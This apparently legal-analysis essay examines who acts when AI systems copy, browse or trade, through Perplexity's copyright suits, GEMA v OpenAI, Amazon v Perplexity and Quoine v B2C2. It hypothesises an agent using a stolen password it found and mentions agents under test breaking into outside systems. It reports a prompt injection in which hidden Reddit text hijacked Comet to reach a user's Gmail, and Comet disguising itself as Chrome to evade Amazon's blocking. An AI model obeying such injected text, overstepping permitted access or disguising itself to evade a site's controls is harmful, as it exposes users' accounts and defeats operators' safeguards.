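Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary publisher, Merriam-Webster, had made a related argument in their own suit against Perplexity. According to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025), they argued that copying inputs and generating outputs are parts of one integrated system, and that Perplexity should not be able to split that system to shift liability to its users.

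Treating the process as a whole does not always help a copyright owner. In *White v. DistroKid* it helped the company, because a user's upload had started the process. The newspapers' case is different if, as they allege, Perplexity started collecting their articles before any user asked about them. But Cablevision had also built its system and arranged its supply of programmes before anybody pressed record, so the newspapers need to show more than that Perplexity prepared in advance.

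Garhart argues that the system's design may supply the extra element. The volition doctrine has never required an intention to infringe, only that the defendant's own conduct caused the copying. If engineers build a system to crawl restricted articles, keep them in usable form and produce answers that replace them, he reasons, designing it may itself be the volitional act, even though no employee selects an article when a question comes in. He thinks Perplexity will probably not win dismissal on this ground and regards its later prospects as uncertain. But Cablevision's engineers made deliberate choices too. The design argument seems more persuasive when the system is left to choose what to copy, which Cablevision's recorder never did.

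A ruling under a related law gives the newspapers some help. Reddit accused Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that supplies search data, of getting around a technical barrier called SearchGuard. The statute forbids circumventing such barriers, whether or not the person also infringes copyright in the usual way. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that Perplexity was a direct circumventor, because it set the parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". That description makes it harder for a company to argue that its users do everything. But the court was deciding only whether Reddit's allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and circumventing a barrier is a different act from making a copy.

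### The other suits, and no ruling yet

Perplexity has made the same argument against other publishers. In November 2025 it asked Judge Jennifer Rochon to dismiss Britannica's claim about answers, saying the claim rested on users' "atypical usage", as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports. In August 2026 it asked a judge to narrow CNN's suit over stories, videos and images, arguing that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

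News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no ruling on any of these motions, so the point is undecided. It may remain undecided for some time if the judges want to see evidence first. In the newspapers' cases, the parties proposed 15 September 2027 as the date to start arguing over summary judgment, which decides a case on the evidence without a trial.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

When a court finds that a user made the copy, the copyright owner can normally claim secondary liability instead. The Supreme Court made that much harder in March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were pirating songs. They had evidence that Cox knew about specific repeat infringers and had relaxed its policies for dealing with them, as well as internal emails that a jury could read as contempt for the law.

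Cox won anyway. As Perplexity AI quotes the decision, a provider is contributorily liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

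Under the older test in New York, a party was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Times relied on that theory in its earlier suit against Microsoft, and Perplexity now considers the 2025 ruling in that suit obsolete. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the reasoning, observed that the majority had also closed off liability for aiding and abetting, which the common law imposes on people who knowingly help a wrongdoer.

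If Judge Preska decides that Perplexity's users make the copies, the newspapers would first have to show that Perplexity encouraged infringement or built a service with no other use. They have no realistic chance of showing that the service has no other use, since people can use an answer engine to look up a fact. To show encouragement, they point to advertising that tells users to "skip the links" and get their news from Perplexity's answers. Perplexity replies that nobody owns facts, so an answer that summarises the news need not infringe. It also says that it runs a programme for publishers and has licensed content from some of them, which a company promoting piracy would be unlikely to do. A New York judge let publishers pursue secondary claims against Cohere in November 2025, but that was four months before *Cox*.

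The remaining theory is vicarious infringement, where the newspapers have one clear advantage over the music companies. Perplexity writes the software that produces the answers, so it can probably supervise them much more closely than Cox could supervise its subscribers' downloads. The required financial interest will be harder to prove. The appeals court in the Cox litigation held that flat monthly fees did not count, even when repeat infringers paid them, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. Perplexity says its subscriptions are no different. A service that charged for each article it reproduced would fit the test better.

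Treating the user as the infringer raises a further problem. Perplexity argues that the newspapers have not identified any third party who used its system to infringe. If the Times asked for its own article, it presumably had permission to copy it. A court could then find that the Times, as the user, made the copy lawfully, which would leave no infringement for which Perplexity could be secondarily liable.

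In other cases the infringer would, implausibly, be the subscriber. He might ask an innocent question and receive six paragraphs of somebody's article. Because infringement is a strict liability offence, he could be directly liable unless fair use excused him, while the company that found the article and produced the text would owe nothing for the answer. Few publishers would want to sue their potential readers one at a time.

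This gap covers only the answers. Even if Perplexity won on every point, it would still face the claim that it copied the articles to supply its system, and it could not blame users so easily for that copying. Garhart expects the litigation to depend more on fair use than on volition, because a detailed account of a paywalled article may replace the original in the market. He said a win on volition would narrow the case without ending it, but he was assuming the older test for contributory infringement, and such a win would help Perplexity more after *Cox*.

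### The song lyrics in Munich

A German court has rejected the argument that the user is responsible. GEMA, which represents songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of well-known German song lyrics when users asked for them. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns and do not store specific texts, and that users were responsible because no lyrics would appear without their input (Euronews, 2025).

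The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found reproductions both inside the model, which had memorised the lyrics, and in ChatGPT's answers. A German exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) covered the preparation of the training material but not the memorisation.

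Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reproduces the court's press release, which gives several reasons for holding OpenAI responsible for the answers. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data and trained the models on them, and it was responsible for the models' architecture and for the memorisation. The users had typed only simple prompts, and the models generated the specific content. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* describes the prompts as merely triggering the model's internal processes. The court accepted that removing lyrics from a trained model may be technically hard, but still left it to the provider to prevent further infringements.

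The disagreement with *Cartoon Network* is fairly deep. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a particular song's lyrics has chosen the work, just as Cablevision's customer did. The American judges treated the customer's command as decisive, while the Munich judges gave more weight to where the content came from and who put it there.

Their reasoning would only partly apply to Perplexity, where the disputed text typically comes from pages the system retrieves and not from the model's memory. A German judge could still hold Perplexity responsible for the system's architecture and its choice of sources. The reference to simple prompts might also allow a different result if a user went to great lengths to extract a text. That would not help Perplexity much, because "What are the first five paragraphs" is a very simple prompt.

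OpenAI has appealed, and *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case summary, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The law professor Förster (2026) notes that some German scholars agree with the finding that memorisation in a model is a copy. In July 2026 the regional court that ruled against OpenAI also ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose AI generates music (LG München I, 2026). Among other things, it ordered Suno to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth for training in the United States. That part of the order concerns the company's own training, so it doesn't show who acts when a user types a prompt.

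### How far a prompt resembles a button

Recording a programme and prompting a chatbot can differ in how much the person decides before the machine takes over. A customer who presses record has already chosen the programme, which leaves the machine nothing to decide. A prompt can be just as specific, but it can also leave the system to find a source, decide how much of it to use and choose the words.

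| System and request | What chose the work | What determined the content of the copy | Who made the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cablevision: record a programme | The customer | The broadcast itself | The customer |
| MP3tunes: store a song, with its cover added | The company's software | The picture on Amazon | The company |
| ChatGPT: give the words of a song | The user | The model | OpenAI, subject to appeal |
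| Perplexity: give the contents of a named article | The user | The article and the model | Undecided |
| Perplexity: answer a general question | The search system | The sources and the model | Undecided |

The comparison with a button is poor when the user asks a general question. Suppose she asks what caused a train crash, and the answer repeats four paragraphs from the Tribune. She chose neither the newspaper nor the wording and may not realise that she is reading a copy. Her situation is close to that in *MP3tunes*, where users had not requested the album covers. Perplexity itself says that a company can be directly liable when its system copies without a user's request. It would have to argue that a request for information is also a request for whatever copying the system does to supply it.

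The complaints include an intermediate case, in which the prompt asks for "a detailed summary of this article". The user has picked the article, but a summary in new words might not infringe. If the model repeats the reporter's sentences instead, the system's choice of wording has turned a possibly lawful request into an unlawful copy.

A prompt for a summary also resembles a request to a copy shop's employee, because both leave part of the work to someone else's judgment. The *Cartoon Network* judges distinguished such a request from a command to a machine. Perplexity can answer that a language model is not a person and so has no volition. But if the model is only an instrument, its selections must be attributed to someone, and the company that configured it is a better candidate than a user who did not know the model was selecting anything.

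The newspapers' best examples, however, don't match their best legal argument, which applies when a user asks a general question. All eleven of the registered works for which they give examples appeared after prompts that asked for a named article or included its title. Perplexity has a difficulty too, because if it persuades a judge that such prompts are atypical, a ruling on them will have little bearing on the answers most of its users receive.

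Denicola's test, which looks for a connection between the system's owner and the particular work, would avoid the question of whether entering a prompt is like pressing a button. Perplexity would have little connection to an article that a user pastes in, but a much closer one to an article that its own search system supplies. It already has agreements with some publishers, so it is better placed than its users to know which sources it may reproduce.

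## Amazon v. Perplexity and who visits a website when an agent browses

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an AI agent that can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity under a federal anti-hacking statute. In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the statute to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

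### How Comet shops

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome or Safari, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon tells the Assistant to find a phone charger for under $20 and put it in her basket. The browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends the page to her computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on the third charger in the list. The Assistant clicks, the browser sends Amazon a new request, and the cycle repeats until the charger is in the basket.

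Her computer therefore exchanges web pages with Amazon, and screenshots and instructions with Perplexity. On the facts the appeals court accepted, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges also wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

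Amazon has trouble telling the Assistant from the customer. A website recognises a returning customer partly by cookies, small pieces of data stored in her browser. An agent that works inside the browser can use the same cookies. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that, to the website, such an agent is "basically the user", even if the company running the AI model never sees her password.

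A browser also sends each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the type of browser. Amazon wanted this string to show when the Assistant was active so that Amazon could block it. Comet instead sent the same string as Google Chrome. New browsers often imitate popular ones because some websites give unfamiliar browsers worse service, and Chrome's own string includes the names Mozilla and Safari.

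Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to get round it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that it had no permission to enter customers' accounts with "disguised or obscured" agents. Amazon sued a few days later.

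### The hacking statute and the March injunction

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed one's authorised access, and so obtain information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in interstate commerce, including Amazon's. A company can also sue under the Act if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year. California has a similar statute that also applies to a person who causes a computer to be accessed.

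Most cases under the Act have been about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and the rule he broke only limited his reasons for using it. The Court described the test as whether a gate is up or down. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that courts have rarely had to decide who accessed the computer.

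Judge Maxine Chesney also focused on authorisation when, on 9 March 2026, she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which Power, a rival social network, had used Facebook members' accounts with their permission and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from both the members, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Chesney likewise reasoned that a customer's consent did not entitle Perplexity to enter the customer's account once Amazon had refused, though she thought the question was close.

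Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

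### "A tool, not a person"

At oral argument in June, the appeals judges looked for a fitting comparison. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters story on Stockopedia.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari. Apple does not visit Amazon when someone shops there using Safari, even if the browser fills in the address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers do much more than fill in forms, because they direct how the Assistant moves around the site.

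Judge Milan Smith's opinion of 4 August largely accepted Perplexity's view and vacated the injunction. Relying on *Van Buren*, he interpreted accessing a computer as entering it. The Act punishes "whoever" does this intentionally, and "whoever" refers to a person. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot itself access anything. Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, since its own servers had no direct contact with Amazon's computers. Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon "with the help of the Assistant".

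The point about "whoever" supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. It rules out the Assistant, but the definition Smith quoted includes companies, so Perplexity is a "whoever" too. Calling the Assistant a tool does not establish whose tool it is. The customer supplied the goal and Perplexity's servers chose the clicks, but the decision depended on the route the messages took.

The same fact helped Smith deal with the precedents. He pointed out that the *Power Ventures* judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analysed authorisation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), by contrast, a trial judge had found no access by a company whose browser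 extension only collected data that Meta had already sent to users. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data. It resembles Power in what it does and BrandTotal in how it connects to the website, and he gave more weight to the connection.

Smith supported the result with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the defendant. The rule also applies in civil cases under the Act, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon's website illegally, a customer who asked it to shop might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding and abetting, and Smith doubted that Congress wanted that.

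Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly and also covers causing access. This part of the opinion is harder to accept, because a company that sends an instruction for every click could reasonably be said to cause the access that follows, even if the customer causes it too. Smith looked for one person who accessed or caused access, much as the judges in *Cartoon Network* looked for one person who pressed the button.

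The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had complained that the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price, but the judges expected customers to blame the Assistant for that. Smith wrote that blocking the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology for no good reason. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, said the ruling was right both legally and technically.

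### What the judges did not decide

The court was only predicting who would win, on an early record. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, the court also did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It allowed that a developer with more control over its agent might itself be entering the website.

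Another footnote mentions Amazon's allegation, which the judges did not resolve, that Perplexity altered the user-agent string after Amazon began blocking the Assistant. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* argues that the alteration could have changed the answer, because a company that designs its product to defeat a particular barrier looks more responsible than one that offers a general tool. It compares such a company to Aereo, which built its whole system around the activity that the broadcasters objected to.

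Wu disagrees, arguing that Amazon's block targeted the customer's choice of software. Her password still worked, so in his view her gate was still up. He adds that *Van Buren* left open whether a barrier unrelated to passwords counts as a gate.

A false label doesn't change which computer sends the request, so it is hard to fit into Smith's account of access. But no customer asked Perplexity to disguise anything. If a court compares what the customer requested with what the company added, as the judges did with the album covers in *MP3tunes*, the disguise is Perplexity's own contribution. That would be a good reason for the court to consider the disguise when deciding authorisation or a tort claim.

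### The petition for rehearing and the new complaint

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's factual findings and had refused to apply one of the court's earlier decisions. Amazon also warned that website owners would lose the ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", even though the owners are best placed to guard against what such agents do. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless".

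The complaint about deference was probably not Amazon's best point, because the panel had found a mistake about the legal meaning of access, and appeals courts do not defer on questions of law. Amazon's practical argument is stronger, because a hijacked or confused agent can place orders from inside a customer's account, and Amazon can't take special precautions against an agent it cannot identify. But that argument supports requiring agents to identify themselves, and the hacking statute is a severe way to do that. On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

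Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's, the August opinion would lose the fact it depends on.

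Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

### The same agent in a data centre

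Many agents do not run on the user's computer. Wu gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI says works on "its own virtual computer". Suppose Perplexity moved Comet's browser to its data centre and showed the customer a live picture of it. She would type the same request and receive the same charger, but Perplexity's machines would request the pages from Amazon instead of hers.

Under Smith's reasoning, the customer is still the one entering Amazon if the Assistant is simply her tool, but Perplexity is the one entering if direct contact between servers is what counts. A court would probably give some weight to that contact. In the Reddit case about circumventing technical barriers, a judge thought it plausible that Perplexity acted directly because it ran the queries itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between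 their own systems and the websites their agents use.

It would be odd for the browser's location to matter so much when the video recorder's location made no difference in *Cartoon Network*. Smith's reference to control might offer a better test, but it has a drawback for Perplexity, whose servers choose the clicks in both designs.

Under Wu's proposal, a company whose agent carries out a user's task would be presumed to share the user's right to access the website, wherever the company's computers are. The company would lose that protection if it used the visit for a project of its own. For instance, Perplexity could use a customer's login to compare prices for her, but not to build its own price database. Wu takes this rule from agency law, which lets an agent do what its principal asks and whatever is necessary or incidental to it.

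Wu also has a useful precedent in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for customers who were entitled to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the California statute. One objection to the errand test is that a website's operator never sees the user's instruction, so it cannot know what the errand was. Wu replies that the operator can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit.

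### Visits that nobody asked for

Smith wrote about an assistant that waits for a request. A harder case is the office purchasing agent that a manager told to keep her company stocked. If it detects that paper is running low and logs in to a supplier's site with the account she gave it, the visit is still fairly clearly hers. She supplied the objective and the password, and internetcases argues that a person can be responsible for steps she never specified when they serve an objective she set.

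Now suppose the agent finds a former colleague's password for a wholesaler's site in an old email and uses it to check prices. The Act requires intentional access. The manager did not intend this visit and may not know that the wholesaler exists. The developer did not know about the visit. The agent is a tool, so its behaviour cannot count as intention. Wu attributes the intention to the user whose errand the agent was running, here the manager, but that is hard to defend if she would have forbidden using the password. Perhaps nobody has violated the Act, even though someone, for practical purposes, used a stolen password. The wholesaler might still sue for negligence, since the opinion does not affect tort claims. The example is plausible, because agents under test broke into outside systems in 2026.

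Hidden text on a website can also hijack an agent if the AI model treats it as the user's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Hidden text on the page took over the agent and gave the attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email from her Gmail.

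The user's browser sent the requests to Gmail, though she had only wanted a summary. The attacker had written the instructions and, in this part of the attack, did not need to contact Google's servers. Few judges would accept that he therefore did not access her email. They would more likely say that he used the Assistant as his tool, because it was serving his purpose and not hers. That would mean that sending instructions to somebody else's browser can be access, and that Perplexity differs from the attacker because it was doing what the customer wanted. This reasoning is much closer to Wu's test than to one based on the route of the messages.

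### Ticket brokers and ordinary customers

The decision reminded Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented beneath McCarthy's article, of *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case over Hannah Montana concert tickets. The facts are still unclear, but he understands that RMG gave its software to ticket brokers, who used it to buy scarce tickets quickly. RMG also routed their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with it, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning means Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether *RMG* means Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other theory.

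The two cases can probably be reconciled, because RMG's network carried the requests to Ticketmaster, whereas Perplexity's servers, on the facts Smith accepted, sent nothing to Amazon. But RMG's relay and Comet's Chrome label had the similar purpose of stopping a website from recognising traffic it wanted to refuse. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a software company helps its users, and to hold it responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He worries that this will produce inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits.

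He also asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. Smith wanted to protect them from prosecution for helping Perplexity, but he did so by treating them as the ones who enter Amazon. A hacking claim against a customer would still be weak, because she has an account and a working password, and under *Van Buren* she does not commit a crime just by using permitted access in a way the owner dislikes. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that the Act was never designed for breaches of contractual rules. However, the Ninth Circuit did not decide the question of authorisation, so the customer's protection comes from other cases.

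Contract is the more realistic risk. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes how LinkedIn failed to use the hacking statute to stop the company hiQ from copying public profiles, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon's customers have also accepted an agreement, and Amazon can close their accounts. Wu found no sign in the record that Amazon has closed anyone's account for using the Assistant. He adds that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' websites.

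A company has obvious reasons not to sue its customers, but a customer it did sue would have little defence. Liability for breach of contract does not normally depend on fault, so she could be in breach even if the agent chose the website and never showed her the rule.

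## Quoine v B2C2 and whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Courts can usually enforce a contract without asking what anyone was thinking, except when one side wants to escape it because of a mistake. That side may succeed if the other side knew about the mistake. In April 2017, two programs traded ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price while nobody on either side was watching. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court held that the programmer's knowledge was what counted. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

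### A password change and a price of ten bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell so that other customers can always find someone to deal with. Its Quoter Program used prices from other exchanges to place Quoine's orders. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the program's error alerts were off. Quoine accounted for about 98 per cent of the market-making trades, so the list of orders slowly emptied.

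Six days later the shortage affected Pulsar, a firm, and Yu Tomita, a trader, who had both borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly checked whether borrowers could afford to buy back the ether they owed at the prices in the sell orders then on the list. Suppose a borrower owes 100 ether. At the usual price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, he needs 4 bitcoin. If the only sellers left want 1 bitcoin per ether, he appears to need 100 bitcoin. The software classified both customers as short of collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

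By then the best price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written nearly all of it, had added a fallback price so the program could keep running if there were too few orders. The fallback price for ether was 10 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether that night for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the usual price, it would have received about 12. The exchange's software didn't check whether the borrowers could pay, and it spent some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

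Quoine reversed the trades the next day and B2C2 sued, citing a term in Quoine's conditions that made a filled order "irreversible". A month earlier, Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that its customers had bought the ether by mistake.

### Why the other side's knowledge matters

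People can't normally escape a contract because they got the price wrong. Judges work out what the parties agreed from what they said and did, since otherwise nobody could rely on an offer. The doctrine of unilateral mistake makes an exception when one party is mistaken and the other knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, *Digilandmall.com*, a seller advertised printers online at the wrong price. One buyer realised the offer was too good to be true and told his friends, who bought printers too. The court did not let them enforce the bargain.

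Singapore law has two versions of this exception. A contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a term, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If that party didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside under its more flexible equitable powers, provided the party also behaved unconscionably.

The buyers in *Digilandmall.com* had looked at the price before they ordered, but nobody knew about B2C2's trades until after they had happened. If a court considered only what B2C2 knew when the trades were made, the doctrine of unilateral mistake could never be used against a firm that trades by software. The scholars Low and Mik made this point in a passage that the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted.

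Quoine suggested that the judges imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night and ask what they would have known and agreed. Both courts rejected this as artificial. The parties had chosen to let programs trade for them without reviewing each deal, so there was no meeting to reconstruct.

### What Boonen knew, and when

Thorley looked for a real person instead. He described both programs as deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input, and wrote that they "have no mind of their own". He compared them to a kitchen blender. A cook using a blender knows what she is making while it runs, but trading software carries out choices its programmer made long before. Thorley therefore looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the software.

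The appeal judges extended the period in which Boonen's knowledge counted up to the moment of the contract. If he had discovered on 18 April that orders were disappearing, and had left his program running to profit from the shortage, B2C2 could not have relied on his innocence in 2016. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They did not expect him to have predicted a forgotten password.

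Quoine had some evidence for this. Boonen first set a fallback price close to infinity, then one equivalent to about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 reduced it to 10, partly so that the exchange would not reject his orders. He admitted he hoped to make a profit if anybody accepted. Quoine's expert also noticed that B2C2 had changed its software on 13 April, the day of the password error.

Thorley believed Boonen's explanation that the change on 13 April was a routine adjustment. He also accepted that the fallback was there mainly to keep the program working and to protect the firm from bugs and volatile markets, and that Boonen had not thought in detail about who might pay such a price. Thorley called the price "opportunistic" but not sinister, although he found the question of Boonen's knowledge the "most troubling" part of the case.

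The appeal judges accepted these findings and added another reason for rejecting the defence. In their view, Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, which was not a mistake about a term, since the exchange had bought ether for them at the best available price, as it was designed to do. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. But Thorley refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship, and he left the amount of damages for later.

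Boonen's knowledge was easier to attribute to B2C2 because he was both the programmer and a director of the company. If B2C2 had rented its software from a supplier, it is not obvious why the knowledge of the supplier's programmer should count as B2C2's. The Singapore Court of Appeal also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which would cover a customer who learns of a problem later. It did not have to decide whether a supplier's knowledge also counts as the customer's.

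### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority had set Quoine an almost impossible task by requiring it to show that Boonen knew in advance that any sale at his price could only result from an error. A person who receives a strange offer judges it by what is happening in the market at the time. The majority's test left out market conditions on the night of the trades only because the parties had used computers.

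Mance agreed that the customers were not mistaken about a term, so he relied on equity. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. His best evidence was an email that Boonen sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, reporting a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had recognised as an error as soon as it looked at the trades.

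The majority thought the same email suggested that Boonen was innocent, because a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would not have reacted that way. The email is good evidence both that the error was obvious and that Boonen had not planned for it, so the result depends on which of these should matter in law.

The judges also disagreed about who had accepted the risk. The majority thought that people who choose to trade without reviewing their deals should not get "another last look" from a court. Thorley had listed seven precautions that Quoine failed to take, including a circuit breaker to stop trading when orders ran out and a contract term allowing it to cancel abnormal trades. Quoine added such a term in September 2017. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", replied that parties could nearly always have written a better contract, and that the law of mistake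 exists for cases in which they didn't. He added that the same breakdown could have happened without anyone being at fault, for example if a mouse had eaten a cable.

Mance's test fits most people's sense of fairness better, but it is harder to apply in fast markets. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance would not have undone a trade at the expense of innocent buyers. Nobody argued that there were any here, but an agent that resells within milliseconds would regularly raise that problem. The test also works best for glaring errors, such as a price 250 times too high. Traders might disagree about whether a price 20 per cent too high was a mistake.

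### Contracts that no human reviewed

Both Singapore courts assumed that a program can bind the person who uses it, even if nobody sees the contract. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit had reached a similar view in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), where an insurer tried to blame its computer for reinstating a policy.

Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had let his car insurance lapse. At 12.45 a.m. on 4 October 1969 he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, what had happened. Dame forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. The computer then reinstated the policy from 12.01 a.m., 44 minutes before the accident. By the time the company posted notice of the reinstatement on 10 October,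 its claims staff had known about the accident for four days.

State Farm argued that it could not have knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because the department that handled the payment learned of the accident too late to stop the computer. The judges disagreed. They wrote that people are at fault if a computer does not "think like a man", and that the company must be charged with what its "other hand knows and does".

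The two cases fit together fairly well. In *Bockhorst*, State Farm's computer made the decision and its employees had the relevant knowledge. The judges combined the two because both belonged to the company, so they did not need to ask what the programmer had been thinking. In *Quoine*, no employee of B2C2 knew about the breakdown in time, so the judges had to consider what the programmer had been thinking. *Bockhorst* suggests that judges should first look for anyone in the company who knew something relevant at the time, and the Singapore appeal judges' longer period allows this.

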